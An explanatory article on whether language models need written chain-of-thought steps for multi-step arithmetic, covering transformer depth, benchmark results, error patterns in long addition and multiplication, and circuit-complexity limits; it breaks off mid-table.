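# Whether language models need chain-of-thought reasoning for multi-step arithmetic, and how that depends on the model

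## The question and the kinds of arithmetic it covers

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. When asked "What is (17 + 25 − 8) × 3?", it can give the number immediately, which is called a direct answer, or first write out its intermediate reasoning, which is called a chain of thought (CoT). Experiments since 2021 have shown that models often answer correctly with a chain of thought when they would have been wrong without one. Researchers still disagree about why it helps and whether a larger, better-trained or differently built model would need it at all. Arithmetic is useful for studying these questions because anyone can check the answers and experimenters can raise the difficulty by one digit or one step at a time.

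### How a transformer produces an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, single digits or short groups of digits from a fixed vocabulary. Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers, typically dozens of them. In each layer, an operation called attention brings information to every position from the positions before it, and a small network then transforms the result at each position. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the program picks one token and appends it to the text. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, yields one new token. To produce the next token, the model repeats the procedure on the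 longer text.

Within a pass, all positions and all the units of a layer work in parallel, but results move only upward through the layers. A result that first exists in layer 30 is available to layer 31 and above, but not to the layers below, which have already finished. The number of layers therefore limits the serial depth of a pass, which is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each must wait for the one before. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) suggested in *Show Your Work* that this explains at least part of the trouble language models have with calculation. With a fixed number of layers, a model cannot spend more computation on a hard sum than on an easy one before it has to produce output.

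Suppose a model answers the example at the head of this section immediately, and 102 is a single token in its vocabulary. Then one forward pass has to do the whole calculation. If the network follows the order a person would, some layers add 17 and 25 to get 42, later layers subtract 8 to get 34, and still later layers triple the result. The numbers 42 and 34 never appear in the output. If they exist at all, they are patterns in the vectors. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of multi-step reasoning, calls this implicit reasoning and collects evidence that networks compute intermediate results and pass them from layer to layer.

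Now the same question in steps. The model writes "17 + 25 = 42", then "42 − 8 = 34", then "34 × 3 = 102". Producing the token 42 takes one addition. Once 42 stands in the text, it is input like any other token: it enters the next pass at the bottom layer, and every layer of that pass can make use of it. The model now has fifteen or more passes at its disposal where it had one, and none of them has to carry out more than a single operation. The written token also fixes the value. As Nye and colleagues point out, a pattern inside the network can be slightly off and the error can grow from step to step, whereas a token is either 42 or some other token. (The reverse holds too. If the model writes 43, every later pass has a 43 in front of it.)

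Writing a step does not change the network's depth, but it restarts the count at the first layer. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on a measure of this kind that Google DeepMind researchers proposed, the length of the longest path through a computation that does not pass through anything a person could read. If written tokens count as readable and the network's internal vectors do not, a model that answers directly must finish the calculation in one long unreadable stretch, while a model that writes its steps can use many short ones.

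The difference can also be stated formally. Let *x* be the question, *a* the answer and *r*₁, …, *r*ₖ the written steps. A model answering directly draws *a* from *p*(*a* | *x*). *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes chain of thought as drawing the steps and answer together from *p*(*r*₁, …, *r*ₖ, *a* | *x*). This joint probability is the probability of the steps given the question, times the probability of the answer given the question and the steps. If correct working ends in "34 × 3", the second factor can be close to 1 for the answer 102, even in a model for which *p*(102 | *x*) is small.

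### Three families of calculation

How much chain-of-thought reasoning a model needs for a calculation depends on how much of the calculation it can do in parallel. Three types of task are quite different in this respect.

Chained sums and word problems involve a handful of operations on small numbers. The example above can be solved one step at a time, with the subtraction using the sum and the multiplication using the difference, but it can also be solved partly in parallel. Multiplying 17, 25 and 8 by 3 separately gives 51, 75 and 24, and 51 + 75 − 24 = 102. The three products do not depend on one another, so a network could compute them in the same layers. Similarly, adding eight numbers from left to right takes seven operations in a row, but adding them in pairs takes three rounds. A network is therefore limited by the shortest route it has learned, which need not be the textbook one.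 Word problems are also difficult for a reason that has little to do with calculation, because the model must first work out from the wording which operations to perform, and sometimes must supply one that the wording leaves out, such as converting feet to inches.

Big-number arithmetic is the addition, multiplication or division of numbers with many digits, and it consists of many trivial operations. In 29 + 57, the column sums 9 + 7 and 2 + 5 can be computed independently, but the tens digit of the answer also depends on the carry from the units. A carry can affect every digit of the result, including the first, as when 4567 + 5432 = 9999 becomes 4567 + 5433 = 10000. School addition therefore starts at the right, but a model that answers directly in the usual notation writes from the left, so it has to work out all the carries before its first token. If the answer takes several tokens,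 the model gets several passes, but the later ones come too late for the first digit. The carries don't have to be worked out one column at a time, however. A column whose digits add up to 10 or more always sends a carry, a column at 8 or less never does, and a column at exactly 9 sends one only if it receives one. Neighbouring columns classified this way can be merged in pairs, so the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of digits. In multiplication, all the partial products (one digit of the first number times one digit of the second) can be computed in parallel, and the sequential steps lie in adding them up. Long division as taught in school is more sequential, because each digit of the quotient depends on the remainder left by the previous digit.

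In iterated computation, each step uses the result of the previous one. For example, starting with 3 and repeatedly squaring the number, adding 1 and keeping the remainder after division by 97 gives 10, 4, 17, 96, 2. For rules of this kind, there is in general no known way to skip steps. Some other repeated computations do have shortcuts. Doubling a number ten times is the same as multiplying it by 1,024. One of the small programs on which Nye and colleagues tested their models contains a loop that doubles its input twice, which can be replaced by multiplying by 4. Because a task that looks like iterated computation may have a shortcut, a correct direct answer does not prove that the network went through the steps.

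### Scratchpads and chain-of-thought prompting

Nye and colleagues tried a task from each of these families. They trained models to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" before giving the answer, using examples that showed the complete working. For 29 + 57, the training text recorded 9 + 7 as "6, carry 1", then 2 + 5 + 1 as 8, then the result. They fine-tuned (further trained) existing models with 2 million to 1 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, on 100,000 additions of numbers with one to eight digits. Above a certain size, models with the scratchpad could do the task, whereas models trained only on questions and answers failed at every size. On numbers of nine and ten digits, longer than any in the training set, the models without a scratchpad failed completely, while those with one improved steadily with size.

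The scratchpad gave smaller gains on the other two tasks. For polynomials, where the model could work out each term separately and then add, accuracy rose from 8.8% to 20.1% in a 137-billion-parameter model given only a few examples in its input, and from 31.8% to 50.7% in a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model. For small synthetic programs with loops, fine-tuned models predicted the output correctly in 20% of cases when they answered directly and in 41.5% when they wrote down the state of the variables line by line. On real programs, the scratchpad helped only after the model had enough training data to learn how to write the steps. With only 374 training problems, direct prediction solved 10.3% of the test problems and the scratchpad 5.1%. When about 17,000 programs that the model had written were added to the training data, direct prediction solved 5.1% and the scratchpad 17.3%.

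Nye and colleagues checked whether the scratchpad models did better simply because their training examples showed the method as well as the result. They took a model that had learned addition with the scratchpad and trained it further to answer directly. The earlier training gave no significant benefit, so the steps had to be present when the model answered. However, they tested only an abrupt change from full working to none, not removing the steps gradually.

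Nye and colleagues trained most of their models to use the scratchpad, but on the polynomials, a few worked examples in the input improved results without further training. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used only such examples. They placed eight word problems, with solutions worked out in everyday language, before the question, and a large enough model continued in the same style. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the two methods more sharply. It treats the scratchpad as a working memory in which the model stores results for reuse, which a chain of thought does not explicitly manage. The mechanical difference seems slight, because both methods keep earlier results in the text, where the model can attend to them.

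The main test was GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems that take several steps to solve. The figures below are percentages of correct answers. Google made LaMDA and PaLM, and OpenAI made GPT-3.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| LaMDA | 8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| PaLM | 8 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 | 9.6 | 29.9 |
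| LaMDA | 68 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 540 | 17.9 | 56.9 |

Wei and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting helps only at around 100 billion parameters, and that smaller models write fluent but illogical reasoning that makes their answers worse. In some of their results, the threshold was lower. PaLM with 62 billion parameters tripled its score on one set of word problems, though its score on another, SVAMP, slipped from 48.2% to 46.7%. They also note that larger models tend to differ in other ways, such as how much computation was used to train them, so the 100 billion figure is best read as a description of the models of 2022.

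The MAWPS benchmark is more informative here because it sorts its word problems by the number of operations. On problems with a single operation, the largest PaLM scored 94.1% both directly and with written steps. On problems with several operations, it scored 42.2% directly and 94.7% with steps. The gap was wider for the 62-billion-parameter model, which scored 87.9% directly and 85.6% with steps on single operations, but 7.3% directly and 73.7% with steps on several. These models could do the individual sums but mostly could not combine them without writing out the steps.

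Wei and colleagues also tested why written steps help, using LaMDA with 137 billion parameters on GSM8K. When the model wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning, which gave it extra tokens without content, it scored 6.4%, against 6.5% for direct answers and 14.3% for a chain of thought. When the reasoning came after the answer, it scored 6.1%, so the steps evidently help only if the model can use them to produce the answer. Writing only the equation gave 5.4%, although this did help on simpler collections of one- and two-step problems. As that last result indicates, much of the difficulty in GSM8K lies in finding the right equation. When Wei and colleagues had a calculator do the arithmetic in the largest PaLM model's reasoning, the score rose only from 56.9% to 58.6%. Of 50 wrong LaMDA solutions they examined, 54% had major errors in understanding or coherence. A large gain on word problems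 therefore shows that writing out steps helps with the whole task, including understanding the problem, and measuring the effect on calculation alone requires problems without a story.

Later work showed that asking a model to explain its reasoning is enough to make it write out the steps, without worked examples, as the tutorial *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) illustrates. Worked examples still gave higher accuracy on the arithmetic benchmarks where researchers compared the two methods. Developers then trained models, called reasoning models, to write a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives GPT-5 Thinking as an example. Users often see only a summary of this text, or none of it. An experiment on direct answers therefore has to rule out hidden reasoning, or it will attribute to a single pass through the model an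 answer that took thousands of passes.

### What "necessary" can mean

The claim that a model needs written steps can mean three different things, and the results above support them to very different degrees.

"Need" can mean that no transformer with a given number of layers could do the arithmetic without intermediate steps, however it was trained. Only a proof can establish this, and the available proofs concern problems that grow without limit. Pan and colleagues cite a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that a transformer of constant depth cannot solve inherently serial problems whose computation grows with the input. Such a proof does not settle whether the steps are necessary for inputs up to some fixed size. Nye and colleagues remark that a transformer may be large enough to memorise, in effect, the solutions to all inputs up to a certain length.

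The steps may instead be necessary for a particular trained model, whose weights do not produce the answer directly, though other weights in the same architecture might. Nye and colleagues' failures on direct addition are of this kind. Models of up to a billion parameters did not learn a working method from 100,000 examples, but this does not settle whether such a method exists. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes one way this can happen. A model may master every step in pretraining and still struggle to combine them because the training text never showed how they fit together.

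In the weakest sense, a model needs chain-of-thought steps if it is less accurate without them. The largest PaLM model solved 42.2% of the multi-step problems in MAWPS without writing out any steps, and more than twice as many with them. The answers were free-form numbers, which are hard to guess, so the model could do some multi-step arithmetic without the steps. The line between "cannot" and "can, but less accurately" is partly the experimenter's choice, because it depends on the pass mark and on how many steps the test problems require.

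A proof of one of these claims is easily mistaken for a proof of another. A theorem about sequences of unlimited length does not establish whether a given model can multiply two three-digit numbers without written steps, and a model that learns to do so does not refute the theorem. Researchers hold three views on why written steps help. On the depth view, a forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so a calculation that needs more serial steps than those layers can perform has to be written out, however good the training was. On the training view, existing models have enough layers for much of the arithmetic they get wrong, but ordinary training does not lead them to a method that works. On the capability view, the need for written steps is a matter of degree and shrinks as models improve, so a later generation can answer directly what an earlier one could only work out in writing.

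## Where models fail when they must answer at once

The depth view, the training view and the capability view all have to explain the same measurements, which are harder to make than they look. The prompt "What is 48,213 × 7,096? Write just the answer" may not test direct arithmetic, because a current model may write hundreds of tokens of hidden reasoning before the visible number, run a short program, or repeat a product from its training text.

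### What a fair test requires

To measure how well a model does arithmetic without chain-of-thought reasoning, an experimenter has to turn reasoning off and confirm that it is off, deny the model a calculator, use new random problems, accept only exactly correct answers, and give the same model the same problems with reasoning on. Few published tests meet all these conditions, and each omission shifts the results differently.

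Models can still reason when asked for only the answer. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), a study of how well models count objects in pictures, asked for answers only, at a low reasoning setting, and then checked the providers' token counts. Gemini 3.7 Flash used a median of 480 hidden reasoning tokens per answer and Grok 4.20 used 1,894, while the Qwen models used none. For pictures with 150 objects, the median for Gemini 3.7 Flash was 3,146. Hidden reasoning that increases with difficulty can mask the drop in accuracy that a test of direct answers is meant to find.

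The token count is the best available check that a model answered at once. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a set of tests from September 2026, told OpenAI's model to give the final answer as the first token of its reply, and confirmed that the hidden reasoning token count was zero. Some experimenters limit the length of the reply instead. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) did this with models that have no hidden reasoning phase, and notes that a reply of *m* tokens still takes *m* forward passes. A model that writes digits in groups of three therefore needs six passes for an 18-digit product, and one that writes single digits needs eighteen, even if neither shows any working.

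Letting a model use a calculator hides the failure. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on addition. As the numbers grew longer, accuracy dropped well below 100% for every system except Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which usually wrote a short Python script. Its remaining errors occurred when it did not use the script or copied the result wrongly. Outsiders cannot fully rule out hidden use of such tools in commercial models.

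A correct answer to a fixed problem doesn't show that the model calculated it. For the informal web page *LLM Mental Math*, the tester gave 67 models the same seven multiplications, five times each, ranging from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 right. But the models may have seen the products in training, because several of the factors are runs of consecutive digits, which people like to type into calculators and write about. Without token counts, we also can't rule out that the models did long multiplication in hidden text.

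Lenient scoring also inflates a model's measured accuracy. Bie and colleagues counted a response as correct if any number in it was correct, so "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" would pass when the sum is 1234. This probably makes little difference when the model is asked for only the answer. Partial credit for nearly correct answers can change the results much more.

Finally, a low direct score alone does not show that written steps would help, because the model may simply be bad at arithmetic. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) compared answer-only and step-by-step responses from the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo-3 on two-, four- and six-digit additions at three stages of its training. Written steps brought a statistically significant gain, of 6.2 percentage points, only at the last stage, after reinforcement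 learning (training that rewards correct answers). However, Dalton counted only problems on which both responses ended within 2,048 tokens. This left 291 problems for the last stage, compared with 383 for the first, because the fully trained model sometimes never stopped writing. The gain could have been smaller if he had scored unfinished reasoning as wrong.

### Long numbers

*Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest comparison of models at different reasoning levels. It tested eight models from 2025 on nine tasks: finding the smallest or largest number in a list, choosing the interval a number falls in, sorting, addition (including subtraction), multiplication, division, powers and roots, means, and standard deviations. Each task had 500 random problems, with numbers ranging in size from 10⁻¹⁴ to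 10¹⁵ and having up to 15 significant digits. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators, Python or any other tool, but they could not see what the commercial models did internally, so they treat those models' scores as upper bounds.

Besides exact matches, they used a measure that gives partial credit. For a correct answer *y* and a model's answer *ŷ*, they first compute the relative error

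sMAPE = |*ŷ* − *y*| / (|*y*| + |*ŷ*|)

and then

log-sMAPE = −log₁₀(sMAPE) / 15, with a maximum of 1.

If the correct answer is 123,456 and the model gives 123,556, the relative error is 100/247,012, or about 0.0004. Its negative logarithm is 3.39, and the score is 3.39/15 = 0.23. The score is roughly the number of digits before the first error, divided by 15. It helps show how an answer goes wrong, but it can rank results in the opposite order from exact-match accuracy. On addition, Gemini 2.5 Pro made fewer but larger errors with maximal reasoning than with minimal reasoning, so its exact-match accuracy rose from 82.2% to 91.0% while its score on this measure fell from 99.6% to 97.4%.

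The table gives the exact-match percentages for the five models that Kreitner and colleagues ran both ways, with the average number of tokens per multiplication. "None" means the model did no separate reasoning. "Minimal" is the lowest setting they used for the other models, which still allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro 128 tokens of reasoning.

| Model | Reasoning | Addition | Multiplication | Division | Tokens per multiplication |
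|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | minimal | 76.6 | 14.2 | 6.6 | 21 |
| GPT-5 | maximal | 98.4 | 97.8 | 91.4 | 8,749 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | none | 74.6 | 20.2 | 16.4 | 12 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | maximal | 92.4 | 63.6 | 54.0 | 6,921 |
| Qwen3 235B | none | 64.4 | 18.2 | 15.6 | 22 |
| Qwen3 235B | maximal | 92.0 | 64.2 | 47.0 | 5,789 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | minimal | 82.2 | 20.6 | 21.8 | 101 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | maximal | 91.0 | 42.2 | 48.0 | 11,901 |
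| Gemini 2.5 Flash | none | 72.2 | 13.6 | 17.4 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | maximal | 84.0 | 27.8 | 31.6 | 13,698 |

Nearly all the models could sort numbers and find the largest or smallest with or without reasoning. They could mostly add without it too. No model solved a quarter of the multiplication problems without reasoning. Kimi K2, which has no reasoning mode, did best at 23.2%. But it averaged 78 tokens per multiplication against 13 per addition, so it probably wrote out some working for some problems despite the instruction not to.

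Those direct scores can be used to estimate how large the factors can get before models fail. Kreitner and colleagues drew the total number of significant digits in the two factors evenly from 2 to 34, so about 15% of the problems have six digits or fewer in total. A model that solved all of these and nothing harder would score 15%, close to GPT-5's 14.2%. For the models that scored around 20%, the same estimate gives about eight digits in total. These figures are rough, since real models presumably fail gradually, but they suggest that direct multiplication in 2025 stopped working at around three digits by three, or four by four.

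Kreitner and colleagues say that models need between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single calculation. This range fits most of the reasoning models on the harder tasks, such as GPT-5, which averaged 16,165 tokens per division and 28,086 per power or root. GPT OSS 120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, is an exception. It solved 87.2% of the multiplications with an average of 1,820 tokens and never averaged more than 3,133 on any task. Gemini 2.5 Flash used more than seven times as many tokens on multiplication but solved only 27.8%. The token counts therefore depend at least as much on how a model has learned to reason as on how much working the arithmetic needs.

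### Why addition survives and multiplication does not

A carry can run through a whole sum, but it rarely travels far. Only a column that adds up to exactly 9 passes on a carry from its right, and for random digits this happens one time in ten. The next column to the right therefore settles the carry in 90% of cases, and the next two settle it in 99%. A network that uses only the two columns to the right of each digit will get almost every digit right without learning to handle long chains of carries.

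Multiplication has no approximation for the whole answer that takes equally little computation. If the digits of the two numbers are *a*₀, *a*₁, … and *b*₀, *b*₁, …, counted from the right, then column *k* of the product sums the partial products *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ with *i* + *j* = *k*. Kreitner and colleagues note that multiplication in any positional notation consists of this operation, a convolution, followed by carrying. Two 9-digit numbers have 81 partial products. Nine of them fall in the middle column, where they can add up to 729, so the carry can be in the seventies or eighties instead of 0 or 1. To get one middle digit right, the network needs all nine products from that column and most of those from the columns just to its right.

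Together, the two measures give an estimate of how many leading digits GPT-5 got right with minimal reasoning on the problems it failed. The average was about eleven out of 15 for addition and about three for multiplication. The failed sums were mostly correct apart from a slip, whereas the failed products were about the right size but wrong after the first few digits.

Bie and colleagues studied errors in addition more closely by giving each model 100 random pairs of numbers at every length from 1 to 100 digits and asking for just the answer. Some models may have reasoned before replying, so the results are upper bounds on their accuracy without reasoning. Even so, most models made errors at 20 digits, and accuracy fell further as the numbers grew.

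Two mistakes accounted for 87.9% of the failures in Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% in GPT-5. In the first, called a close carry, the model carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from a column that adds up to 10. In the second, misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. For 555,555 + 123,456, shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006 instead of 679,011.

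Errors on close carries were largely independent. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability *q*, a sum with *n* of them is right with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. About 19% of the columns in a random sum add up to 9 or 10, so a 100-digit addition contains about 19 such columns. With a 1% error rate on each, the whole sum would be right about 83% of the time. Longer sums fail more often here because they contain more close carries, even though the model can do each step.

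Misalignment comes instead from how a model splits numbers into groups of digits. GPT-5 splits a long number into groups of three from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. Bie and colleagues found that its accuracy was significantly higher when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, and that it was sometimes better at a longer sum than at a slightly shorter one. The number of steps therefore doesn't fully determine how hard a sum is for the model. When Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o misaligned numbers, they were most often off by three places, while Gemini, which splits numbers into single digits, was typically off by one.

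### The first digit and the last

Older models already tended to get the beginning of an answer right and the end wrong. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) studied direct multiplication in Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, open-weight models from 2023. They ran each problem many times with random parts of the network switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout, and recorded how much probability the model gave to the correct digit. For 592 × 392 = 232,064, both versions of Llama 2 tested predicted the first digit, 2, correctly and with confidence, but produced the last digit, 4, in only about 20% of the samples.

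Averages over ten problems of each size show the same thing. The last column gives the confidence in the correct final digit when Gambardella and colleagues supplied all the digits before it.

| Model | Digits in the factors | First digit | Last digit | Last digit, with the others supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-13B | 2 × 2 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2-13B | 5 × 5 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
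| Mistral-7B | 2 × 2 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 × 5 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

Someone calculating exactly would show the opposite pattern, because the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the factors. If the factors are 10*A* + *b* and 10*C* + *d*, their product is 10(10*AC* + *Ad* + *bC*) + *bd*, and everything except *bd* ends in a zero. To find the last digit of 592 × 392, the model only needs to compute 2 × 2 = 4. A table of one hundred entries covers every case, however long the numbers are.

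The first digit of a product can depend on every digit of the numbers being multiplied. The square of 316 is 99,856 and the square of 317 is 100,489, so a change of 1 in the units turns a leading 9 into a leading 1. Gambardella and colleagues give an example with 20-digit numbers that differ only in their last two digits. A method that ignores the lower digits will get some of these cases wrong, but they are rare. Rounding 592 × 392 to 600 × 400 gives 240,000, which has the correct first digit. Gambardella and colleagues think the models probably did something similar, though they did not look inside the networks to check.

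The models seem to have missed the easy last digit partly because they failed to track their position in the answer. At the sixth position of 592 × 392, where the last digit belongs, both Llama models' most probable output was the end of the answer. To apply the rule for the last digit, a model has to identify which digit is last, and that requires the length of the product. Supplying the correct earlier digits more than tripled Llama 2-13B's confidence in the correct last digit on the 5-digit by 5-digit problems, although none of those digits is needed to calculate it. Gambardella and colleagues suggest that a network can detect errors in the text so far and then tends to produce more.

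This failure is hard to explain with a simple version of the depth view. Looking up 2 × 2 takes very little depth, and Llama 2 had already made several passes by the time it reached the sixth digit, so a shortage of layers for that multiplication was not why it failed to write a 4. The middle digits, which need many partial products, are a better place to look for a depth limit.

### Long chains of easy steps

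A calculation can also be long because it has many easy steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) built a task in which only the length is difficult. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. It then receives some of the words and has to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The task requires no planning and no knowledge from outside the prompt. A program can generate unlimited new problems.

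In one experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave models all the words in a single message and searched for the largest number of words for which the total was right at least 80% of the time. When the models had to answer directly, none of those tested got beyond six words, including DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, with about a trillion. DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four, but DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of the same model, managed more than 100. The reasoning models differed widely, with limits of 2,176 steps for GPT-5, 432 for Claude-4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

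A small calculation shows why such differences need not mean that one model is twenty times as good at adding as another. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake. The probability that it completes *H* steps without error is *p*ᴴ. To find the length at which this falls to a chosen success rate *s*, set *p*ᴴ = *s* and take logarithms: *H* ln *p* = ln *s*, and so

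*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

At a success rate of 50%, a model with 99% accuracy per step has a horizon of about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy has a horizon of about 693. The horizon is ten times longer because −ln *p* is almost equal to the error rate 1 − *p* when *p* is near 1, which makes the horizon roughly inversely proportional to the error rate. On a test of single steps, the same improvement would raise the score by less than one percentage point.

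The following table uses the formula in reverse to calculate the accuracy per step that would produce the step counts Sinha and colleagues measured at the 80% mark.

| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, best case | 6 | 96.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | 120 | 99.81% |
| Grok 4, reasoning | 384 | 99.94% |
| Claude-4 Sonnet, reasoning | 432 | 99.95% |
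| GPT-5, reasoning | 2,176 | 99.99% |

The horizon also depends on the pass mark. Lowering the mark from 80% to 50% multiplies every horizon by ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or about 3.1, without any change in the model, so the six steps would become about nineteen. This conversion is doubtful for direct answers, because it assumes that the network adds the numbers one at a time, and nobody knows whether it does.

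Sinha and colleagues offer the formula as an aid to intuition, and their measurements don't match it. In a second experiment, the models received one word per message and replied with the new total each time, so every intermediate result was written in the text. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first step. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per step would still have a 50% success rate after 69 messages, but the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15.

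Accuracy per step therefore declined over the run. Sinha and colleagues inserted false totals into the earlier messages and showed that models, including larger ones, make more errors when they see earlier errors. This resembles what Gambardella and colleagues saw with the last digit. But this effect cannot explain the shorter horizon, because a run counts as failed from its first mistake. The models must also have become less reliable while all their previous totals were still correct. Sinha and colleagues did find that the smaller models' accuracy dropped on later messages even after an error-free history. Qwen3 models with reasoning enabled were not affected by earlier errors.

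The limit of six steps is weaker evidence for the depth view than it first appears, because a network could look up all the values in the same layers and add them in pairs instead of one after another. Sinha and colleagues cite theoretical work on sequential tasks in support of the depth view, but acknowledge that their single-message task can in theory be done in parallel. They say that their results describe current models and might change with training on the task. The experiment shows that large models of 2025 had not learned to do the task reliably in parallel.

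Their figures for direct answers are also out of date. In the September 2026 tests with zero hidden reasoning tokens, GPT-6 Astra solved 97% of the school-level word problems in a set called GSM1k and 77% of a set of competition mathematics problems. It made no errors on chains of up to ten look-ups. It also scored 100% on 500 arithmetic problems, as GPT-5.5 had done with reasoning disabled, so this set is now too easy to show where either model's direct arithmetic fails. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, had earlier found a steadier rise in direct-answer ability, with the length of manageable tasks doubling roughly every year. In the same tests, however, Astra solved only 15% of the KenKen puzzles and 20% of a hash task that *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* classes as requiring serial reasoning. In KenKen,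 the solver fills a grid with digits so that marked groups of cells give stated sums, differences, products or quotients.

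## The view that long calculations need written steps because network depth is fixed

GPT-6 Astra can answer most school word problems directly, but it fails four times out of five on a hash task that takes serial reasoning. This is what we would expect if fixed depth limits how long a calculation a model can do without written steps, because the number of layers doesn't grow with the problem. Theorists have formalized this intuition by treating the network as a circuit and proving which problems a circuit of that shape can solve.

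### A forward pass as a shallow circuit

In complexity theory, a circuit is a set of gates wired together without loops, each performing a simple operation on bits. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates on separate paths can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the calculation would take with unlimited parallel hardware. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists study families of circuits, one for each input length *n*, and ask how fast size and depth grow with *n*.

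The class TC0 contains the problems that such a family can solve with constant depth and polynomial size, meaning the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, and each can take any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, which lets a circuit count in a few layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from their earlier proof that a transformer of fixed depth that answers directly can solve only problems in TC0, the class solvable by threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size. The proof assumes that, for an input of length *n*, the numbers inside the network have about log *n* bits of precision, just enough to represent positions and sums over positions. In each layer, attention multiplies numbers, takes exponentials,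 sums as many as *n* weighted values and divides by a total. Threshold circuits can do all of this in constant depth. Because the number of layers is fixed, the circuit for the whole network also has constant depth, and a longer input only makes it wider. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), nearly all known results on transformers without a chain of thought place them inside TC0.

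The limit is tighter if precision stays constant as inputs grow. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer that rounds to a fixed number of bits after every addition can solve only problems in AC0, the class without majority gates. AC0 circuits cannot count the 1s in a long string of bits, or even determine whether their number is odd.

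This matters for arithmetic because multiplication involves counting. To count the 1s in the list 1, 0, 1, 1, one can space the digits out with zeros and multiply by a row of evenly spaced 1s: 1,000,101 × 1,010,101 = 1,010,203,020,201. Split into pairs from the right, the product is 1, 01, 02, 03, 02, 02, 01, and the middle pair is the count. AC0 circuits therefore cannot multiply numbers of unlimited length, although they can add two of them. This agrees loosely with the measurements of Kreitner and colleagues, in which direct addition mostly worked and direct multiplication mostly failed. The agreement is only loose because a model writes a product digit by digit, and here the digits before 03 already hold a running count. The proof only rules out computing the middle digits in one pass from the question alone.

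Most of the negative results also involve the class NC1. Its circuits have gates with only two inputs, and their depth may grow in proportion to log *n*. NC1 contains everything in TC0, and most theorists believe that it contains more, but nobody has proved it. Some problems are NC1-complete, meaning that a very shallow circuit can translate every other problem in NC1 into them. If any of these were in TC0, the two classes would be the same. Theorists therefore argue that a calculation is probably beyond a fixed-depth transformer by showing that it is at least as hard as an NC1-complete problem.

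### What each written token adds

Li and colleagues describe writing a token as resetting the depth of an intermediate result to zero, and use this to simulate circuits of any depth. Given a circuit with *T* gates, their transformer writes *T* tokens, each the output of one gate. The vector that marks each position also stores the next gate's type and the positions of its two inputs. Attention fetches the two values, the rest of the layer computes the gate, and the model writes the result. One drawback is that the construction needs a different transformer for each input length, because these vectors contain the circuit's wiring.

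Merrill and Sabharwal study how the number of written steps affects what a language model can do. They have the model simulate a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, which moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. Each written token records one move. To make the next move, the language model adds up the earlier moves to find its place on the tape, then uses attention to retrieve what it last wrote there. The simulation requires an idealised form of attention and a slight change to how the network normalises its vectors.

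| Written steps, for an input of length *n* | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
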